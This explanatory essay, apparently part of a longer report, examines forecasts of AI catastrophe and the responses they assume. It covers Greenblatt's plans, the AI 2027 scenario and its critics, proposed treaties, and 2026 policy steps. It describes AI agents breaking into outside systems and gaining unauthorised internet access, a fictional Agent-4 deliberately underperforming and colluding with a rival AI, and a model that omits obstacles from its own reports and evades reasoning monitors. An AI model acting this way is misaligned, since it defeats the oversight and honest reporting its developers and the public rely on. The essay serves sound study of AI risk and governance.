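|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years for safety work, while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | A limited share of the company's computing power |
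| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between.

The lead in Plan C is the time a company can spend on safety before its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about seven months behind, which is within Greenblatt's range of two to nine months. But other American companies may be much closer, and a company loses its lead if its model is stolen. A US government that wanted the one to three years of Plan B would therefore have to lengthen the lead, for example by protecting the technology from theft or slowing its rivals.

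Nobody expects people to finish alignment research in a few months without AI help. Under Plan C, the company would quickly get its AIs ready to take over the remaining work. Under Plan D, the small team would get what research it can out of the AIs and prepare for a similar handover. Both plans depend on AI being able to help safely with alignment, which Lifland and Yudkowsky disagree about. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would think that a careful company with a six-month lead is hardly safer than a careless one. Plan A depends less on who is right, because people would have ten years to find out what works.

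Greenblatt puts the unconditional chance of misaligned takeover at about 35%, which limits how pessimistic he can be about the response. If he meant the same thing by takeover here as in his estimates for each plan, and his views had not changed, he can't think Plan E is more than about 41% likely. At 41%, the total risk would be 0.41 × 75% + 0.59 × 7%, or about 35%, even if every other future were as safe as Plan A. The plans in between are riskier than Plan A, so his probability for Plan E must be lower than that.

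Greenblatt's 35% is also a little under half of the 75% he gives for almost no effort. Christiano expected the response to cut the risk from about 50% to 15%, a proportionally larger reduction. So both thought the effort they expected would remove a large part of the risk, and Greenblatt thinks an effort on the scale of Plan A would remove far more.

The 68-point gap between Plans A and E reflects more than a ten-year delay, because under Plan A people also invest heavily in safety and control how fast AI improves. The same delay in a world that otherwise resembled Plan E might achieve very little.

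If governments cooperate because AI has already frightened them, the gap understates what Plan A achieves, but if they cooperate because they are unusually competent, the gap overstates it.

Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on advancing Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest, and he emphasises the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This makes sense if they can change their own companies more easily than they can bring about a treaty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of someone's work could either raise the chance of Plan A over Plan E by one in a million, or raise the chance that a company moves from a plan with a 60% risk to one with a 40% risk by ten in a million. The first choice lowers the overall risk by 0.68 in a million, and the second by 2 in a million. A senior politician, who has more influence on treaties than on companies, could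 reasonably work towards Plan A instead.

### One person's judgement and a panel's median

Greenblatt's figures are one specialist's judgement, while the panel's are medians of its experts' answers. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, and some individual mistakes may cancel out across the panel. But this doesn't remove mistakes that most members share, such as being too confident that the future will resemble the past.

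One forecaster's estimates can differ greatly from those of their peers. The blogger who gave slow progress 3% belonged to a group of superforecasters who gave it 45%, and was the most extreme among them in expecting rapid progress. The blogger may still be right, but the blogger's numbers are a poor guide to what superforecasters think. Greenblatt's 7% and 75% are also one person's estimates, and another alignment researcher might have chosen quite different ones.

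A median hides disagreement, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's first report on the panel, found that across a range of questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In their study of the economy, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. This result concerns growth and jobs, so it may not hold for catastrophes. But in the 2023 debate, the sceptics and the concerned participants also gave nearly identical probabilities of powerful AI by 2100 and very different estimates of the danger.

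Greenblatt's estimates for the two futures, 7% and 75%, have the advantage of resting on one person's beliefs about how AI works, so the gap between them reflects how much difference he thinks the response would make. A gap between two medians may not match anyone's beliefs, because a different person can give the median answer each time.

The panel's median risks for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, don't show how much the typical expert thinks rapid progress raises the risk. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 10% with slow progress, and at 10%, 4% and 20% with rapid progress. Their medians are also 2% and 10%, a fivefold difference, but the first expert thinks rapid progress multiplies the risk by ten and the other two think it doubles it. The institute avoided this problem when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, by calculating the share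 for each expert and then taking the median. It could do the same with the risks under slow and rapid progress, and the typical expert's ratio might be well above or below five.

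## Written scenarios and the responses they assume

Some forecasters write out a possible future month by month, because a panel's estimate of 2% or 10% doesn't show how a catastrophe would happen or who would fail to prevent it. A forecaster who expects governments to step in has to say which officials act, what evidence persuades them and what rival countries do in the meantime. If nobody can write a story that leads to an outcome without making people behave absurdly, that is a reason to doubt the outcome.

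A coherent scenario may still be very unlikely. Each added detail makes it easier to picture but is also one more thing that could be wrong. "AI kills everyone by 2040" must be at least as probable as "AI kills everyone with a biological weapon in 2030", even if the second sounds more convincing.

### A scenario with two endings

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it and collected comments from more than 100 people. They set the story in 2027 because they thought AGI was more likely to arrive then than in any other year, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

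The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 its new system, Agent-3, can do all the work of the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 top programmers sped up 30 times. Its algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because Agent-3 is poor at choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain then trains it to choose better. By September a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and its copies make a year's algorithmic progress every week. If nobody slows down, superintelligence follows in December.

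Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the changes they fitted into 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. Those changes could therefore take about ten weeks, which is too little time to pass almost any law, or five years, which might be enough to negotiate a treaty.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks and rewards honesty only where someone can check it. Its goals become doing AI research and gaining influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. Testers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at alignment work, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. The US government then sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. China's leading developer, which started from a model that Chinese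 spies stole, is two months behind.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which divide at the committee's vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What the company does | Makes quick fixes and lets Agent-4 design its successor | Brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read |
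| What the US government does | Rejects China's offer of a pause and gives AI a growing role in the military | Transfers rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain and later signs a treaty with China |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Outcome | AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030 | Humanity survives, with a small committee in control of the AIs |

Society responds in both endings. Even before the vote, Congress has issued subpoenas, the public is angry and European leaders have demanded a pause. The race ending should trouble forecasters who count on warning events to save humanity, because people notice the warning and it changes nothing. The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but inconclusive, and the committee is afraid of losing to China.

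The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. Most of the benefit comes from how people use that time, above all from switching to a system that can't easily hide its plans. It is doubtful that a few months would be enough. When superintelligence arrives in the story, researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and some beg for more time but don't get it. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called the race ending the only realistic path and wrote that the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

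Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and the two endings are not presented as equally likely.

### How the pace has held up

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If progress continued at that rate, superintelligence would arrive about 49 months after the scenario's publication instead of 32, in May 2029 rather than December 2027.

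Later evidence from Anthropic is closer to the original schedule. In the scenario, about half of normal progress comes from better algorithms. Around the start of 2027, AI makes that half two to three times as fast, so overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times its normal speed. Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's study, which falls within that range, though METR's own estimate is also consistent with a much slower or faster path.

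This helps with only the first part of the story. A correct forecast of how fast AI improves is little help in predicting whether Agent-4 would turn against its developers or how ten frightened people would vote.

### Whether everyone else stands still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027* in July 2025. Kokotajlo reposted it as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) to add comments. Buterin objected that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves.

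In the scenario, medicine can cure most diseases by late 2029, yet biological weapons kill almost everyone a few months later. Buterin found this hard to reconcile. He argued that a world that good at biology should also have better air filters, sensors that detect new pathogens early, and faster treatments. Similarly, AI that finds security holes can help people close them, and a personal AI assistant could warn its owner about manipulation. He concluded that people should spread defensive technology widely and be wary of helping one company or country dominate in the hope that it will behave well.

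*AI 2027* suggests that better defences, such as improved sensors, would not protect against an attacking AI that builds and runs them. Defences do improve in the scenario, but Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, its successor advises the government, and both superpowers let AI design their weapons.

Buterin's objection holds only if people have capable AIs that are independent of the attacker. The scenario does include a rival, since China's AI has different goals from America's and understands what America's is doing, but the two make a secret deal at humanity's expense. This is one of the less plausible steps in the scenario, because either AI might have done better by exposing the other. A deal would also be harder to reach and keep secret among ten AIs than between two. But adding more AIs doesn't help if companies train them all in much the same way and they all end up with a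 reason to get rid of human control.

Some defences don't require trusting an AI. For example, a government could install air filters and stockpile protective equipment before superintelligence exists. These measures might defeat the attack in the scenario, but a superintelligence that already controlled factories and armies could choose a different one.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a much earlier part of the story. They argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Adoption is even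 slower where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

This gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to become supervising AI, and they doubt that AI will far outperform well-equipped teams of people at the tasks that bring power. They also think nobody will put an AI in charge of something important before it has proved reliable at something less important, so people would discover a system with dangerous goals while the damage was still small.

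Their policy is resilience, which means limiting the harm from failures instead of trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. An AI that writes a persuasive email can't know whether its user plans to sell shoes or steal passwords, so the best protection is in email filters and browsers. They object to restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because that concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those companies' security. (They also object to basing policy on probabilities of extinction.)

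*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published by people from both sides in November 2025, states that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI can make itself far more capable inside a company before the outside world has had time to adapt. If it can, slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection, but if AI needs years of real-world use to improve much, society will get warnings and practice in responding before AI becomes far more capable.

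METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic supports the first view, but doubling the pace of progress is far less than making a year's progress in a week.

The point about reliability also has a gap. Testing a system on minor jobs first will catch one that is incompetent or openly disobedient, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power, which is how the AI wins the committee's trust in the race ending. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for accidents and misuse, and weakest for a deceptive AI.

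### Losing control without a takeover

Institutions might also fail without any AI deceiving anyone, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough.

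If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to competitors that don't, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. These losses of human influence also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on people can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment can shape what people want from politics. Most of these steps benefit someone financially, and none looks like a catastrophe on its own.

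Part of this happens even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where alignment succeeds. Most people live comfortably on a basic income, and almost all tax revenue comes from AI companies. The scenario compares the country to a poor one that has discovered huge oil fields. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect most people to do well, but Kulveit and colleagues would ask what those people could do if the government stopped paying them.

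An ordinary response doesn't help much here, because the institutions that would respond are the ones becoming less responsive to human interests. Safety tests on each model would miss the problem, since every AI might be doing exactly what its owner asked. A warning event may never come. Remedies suggested by Kulveit and colleagues include measuring how much influence people still have and limiting AI's influence over important decisions, but a country that adopts such limits alone may fall behind its rivals.

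The argument doesn't show that this outcome is inevitable. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. Voters who still hold power could also pass laws to protect democracy before their labour loses its value, and honest AI advisers might help them see what is at stake. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes AIs that gain power through deals they largely honour, so his 35% leaves out much of this danger. A forecaster who expects alignment to go well could report a low chance of takeover and still think that people will probably lose control.

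### Plan A, a slowdown by agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario about a response that works. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its main story, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. (Greenblatt's safest plan is a separate proposal with the same name.) Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

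Scott Alexander helped write both scenarios and explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American president in the story makes only wise decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Since neither side trusts the other, the agreement relies on tracking chips. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones, so inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory. The two governments also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that leading companies would also have to publish their algorithms.

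The two countries then jointly raise a limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put them to work on alignment until about 2040.

The plan thus aims to prolong the period that Lifland and Yudkowsky disagree about, when AI is skilled enough to help with alignment but too weak to take over. If that period exists and normally lasts a few months, stretching it to several years could greatly lower the risk. But if AI clever enough to solve alignment is also clever enough to escape or sabotage the research, the pause would hold AI at a dangerous level for years. One backup measure for that case is to make deals with misaligned AIs, but *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, expresses doubt that the AIs of 2035 would keep their promises.

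Plan A is a slowdown only compared with the alternative its creators fear. The economy would still roughly double in size every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would have to support nearly everyone else, and the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin well before superintelligence. Alexander proposes paying every citizen a generous dividend and using trustworthy AI forecasters to help improve political decisions. He admits that this part is a pleasant fantasy.

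### Whether anyone could enforce it

Monitoring would be weakest at the beginning. Alexander estimates that the equipment for inspecting data centres would take one or two years to prepare, and the LessWrong reviewer points out that AI can do little to help enforce the deal at the start, though it could do much more later. Some activities will probably remain impossible to monitor for longer. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers verification workable for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

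The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. A reader found this hard to believe, since the same scenario puts superintelligence only about a year away when the pause begins. If progress depended on computing power alone, a year's work would take a project with 1.5% of the chips about 67 years. But the project could use the algorithms that everyone else was required to publish, which might save it most of that time. The estimate therefore depends on how much AI progress comes from ideas that anyone can copy.

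People outside the governments' reach pose a similar problem. If a researcher published a method for building dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. Kokotajlo's side replies that most progress needs a lot of computing power, and that companies have less reason to look for new methods when they can't keep them secret.

Officials could also ignore what the inspectors find. The committee in the race ending had evidence against Agent-4 but talked itself into continuing. A treaty changes the incentives, since a government that knows its rival has stopped has less reason to rush, but regulators may still be too close to the companies or too pleased with their own success.

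### A treaty to stop

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI development well before the point where Plan A would pause it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts all work on more capable general AI, but people could keep using existing systems. The halt would last until development can proceed safely, which MIRI says could take decades.

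The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of runs down to a hundredth of that size. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times the limit, according to figures in *AI 2027*. Because better algorithms and chips will gradually make dangerous AI cheaper to train, MIRI also wants to restrict research in sensitive areas. Plan A requires companies to publish much of the research that this treaty might forbid.

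Under MIRI's approach, nobody would build AIs as clever as the best humans, so success wouldn't depend on controlling them. That makes it the natural choice for someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about using AI to solve alignment. But people would then have to find a solution with little help from AI, or use the time for something else that improves their chances.

The halt also has to last much longer. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Alexander worries about this too, and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

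The two plans also differ in what would follow a collapse. If Plan A broke down in 2037, the race would restart with millions of genius-level AIs and far more chips, perhaps months from superintelligence. If MIRI's treaty broke down that year, developers would start from much weaker systems. But MIRI's halt makes cheating more rewarding. Even a small secret project could end up with the most powerful AI in the world, whereas under Plan A it would have to compete with legal AI that keeps improving.

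The treaty's drafters accept that it would require sacrifices. People would go without useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over research, although the drafters think that danger would be smaller than on the present course. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and manageable failures, so to them these would be large losses for little benefit, but they would look small to someone who accepts Greenblatt's 75% risk of takeover if almost no effort is made to prevent it.

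Even governments that accepted the ban's drawbacks would need to agree on when to lift it. Companies would probably declare the problem solved long before MIRI did, and some experts would tell each government that the other was about to restart.

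## What companies and governments have done so far

Forecasters who give low estimates often assume that warning events will frighten people into acting. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were a first test of that assumption.

The best-known incident came in July, when AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the developer platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI wrote that its models were running with reduced safeguards and did things that conflicted with their tasks' goals, including entering other organisations' systems. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)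 reported that OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These incidents were mild compared with the disasters that forecasters worry about. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. But agents had acted against their developers' wishes, publicly and outside the laboratory, roughly as one would expect in a warning event.

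The table lists the main steps that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legally binding | Who enforces it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | No | OpenAI | Training has resumed |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | If passed | Not yet law | Under revision |
| 12 September | Amodei asks the industry to slow down | No | Nobody | OpenAI has since released a new frontier model |
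| September | OpenAI pauses training again | No | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale |
| 25 September | US and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | No | Nobody | Talks continue |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No | Nobody | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| By the end of September | Federal Trade Commission investigates AI companies | Yes, under existing law | The Commission | Under way |

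### What the companies did

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could safely restart. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August.

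The company also moved resources into safety work, Heath reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That makes the response more impressive than a statement of concern, which would have required no such sacrifice. But agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, so it had a business reason to stop, apart from any concern for humanity's future. It might be slower to stop over a danger that didn't disrupt its work.

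The second pause came in September, after a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut its training off from the internet. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software uses, and Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version. Vitalik Buterin predicted this kind of benefit in his reply to *AI 2027*.

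On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its production systems. The Straits Times noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. By early December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The safety results were mixed, judging by extracts from the company's safety report in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles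 out of reports on its own work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a product it considers unsafe, though the delay was short. A safer successor would be a good outcome only if the tests can still be trusted. According to the commentary, the tests will probably become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, although monitors who see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch attempts at sabotage.

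Anthropic's record is also mixed. In February 2026, before the incidents, it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. After the incidents, it still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in September its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. This fits Rohin Shah's view that promises are a poor guide to what companies will do. But without the pledge, employees and the public have less to hold the company to if the next pause is more expensive.

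OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, not counting the longer hold on its largest run. Even under Greenblatt's Plan C, a careful company would have two to nine months for safety work. OpenAI also used the pauses for the narrower task of repairing the systems that contain its models, which is easier than working out how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

### The accord and the dialogue with China

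On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it isn't legally binding. It carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

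On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines for some of these commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well. Their original promise, made about two months earlier, was vague and had no deadlines. A company that misses a deadline will face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

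On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that officials expect superintelligence in the sense used here. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation, and lawyers expect it to compel testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The commission's chairman has also warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

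The agreement with China came four days before the accord. Both governments said they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

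At that summit Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump told the leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In the same speech Trump said the technology has "some bad elements" that people have to manage very carefully. A day later Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

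If both armies kept to the last of these, it would prevent one step in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where governments hand military power to their AIs. But "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving it with a click, and neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is complying. Unlike Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty, the dialogue sets no limit on how capable an AI anyone may build.

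Governments have been firmer about chips, though mostly because of rivalry. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, and members of Congress from both parties want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These rules are binding, and they might lengthen the American lead, as Greenblatt's Plan B requires, but a longer lead helps only if American companies use the extra time to work on safety. The dispute could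 also make it harder to agree on the shared chip inspections that Plan A needs.

### Laws in force and laws in draft

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty to take care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

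The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's treaty. It was originally meant to stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican sponsor has not yet accepted the changes.

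The bill is a poor example of a response to the summer's incidents. Its sponsors introduced it three days after OpenAI shut down its training service, so they must have written most of it earlier. The rewrite is a better example, though it also followed an election.

In that election, on 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of these voters were probably concerned about electricity bills and water rather than loss of control of AI. The Democrats won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a strong safety law needs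 either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Such a law still has some chance, since a new House caucus on AI safety has chairs from both parties and plans to investigate AI incidents as they occur.

States have done more, and the White House has tried to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some federal broadband money from states whose rules his administration considers onerous. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

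In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill failed in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then won a senate seat from a sitting member of his own party. He plans to try again. The White House's opposition came before the summer, so it doesn't show how the White House would treat the same bill now.

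Since August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to act against a general-purpose AI model, including by having its provider restrict or withdraw it. The Senate negotiators want the US government to have a similar power.

### The odds of a government blocking a release

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Taken as one person's forecast, these numbers mean that if none of the three has done so by 2028, the chance that one will by 2030 is one in three.

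On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the United States issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive was binding and took effect on particular models, unlike any part of the later accord. The survey question was about stopping a release, and Anthropic had already released both models, so the Forecasting Research Institute was right under the rules not to count the directive. Still, it is partial evidence that the government is able and willing to cut off access to a powerful AI.

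Experts who expected an early government restriction pointed to Article 93 and to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint would take the place of government action. The incidents and the election have since made a restriction more likely, but the accord and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are examples of the restraint the second group described. If OpenAI withholds a dangerous model voluntarily, no government has to restrict it, and the forecast of a restriction proves wrong even though the public is just as safe.

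The forecast also has little bearing on the danger that most worries people like Yudkowsky, because a company barred from releasing a model can usually still use it internally for AI research. Someone who accepts both the panel's 25% estimate and Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher should expect that system to arrive before any of the three governments has blocked a release.

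### How far a few months of evidence go

An optimist can point out that people reacted even to events that did little lasting harm. OpenAI stopped work within days, at real cost, and outside evaluators got to look at its internal systems. Rival companies signed a common set of commitments, and the two leading AI powers agreed to report incidents despite distrusting each other. If mild incidents can prompt this much action, a serious one should prompt more, and by then auditors, incident channels and draft laws will already exist. Legislatures are also slow, so Congress was very unlikely to pass a good law in the four and a half months after OpenAI's first shutdown, especially with an election in the middle.

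Pessimists reply that these steps were quick for the same reason they are weak. Companies could pause within days because they needed nobody's permission, and they could restart just as easily. Measures that would still hold when safety becomes expensive take longer to put in place, and the president opposes several of them. People were also responding to misbehaviour they could see, and a deceptive AI might produce no visible incident. OpenAI learned about much of its agents' unauthorised activity only when it went back to look, and its newest model is in some ways harder to monitor than the last.

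Both accounts fit the facts about equally well, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive. In a responsive world, there is a 90% chance that companies react within weeks to incidents like these and a 30% chance that Congress passes a binding law within five months. In an unresponsive world, the chances are 80% and 5%. The actual outcome, a quick reaction and no law, has a 63% chance in a responsive world (0.9 × 0.7) and a 76% chance in an unresponsive one (0.8 × 0.95). The probability that the world is responsive therefore falls from 50% to about 45%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in a responsive world and 50% in an unresponsive one, the overall risk rises from 30% to 32%.

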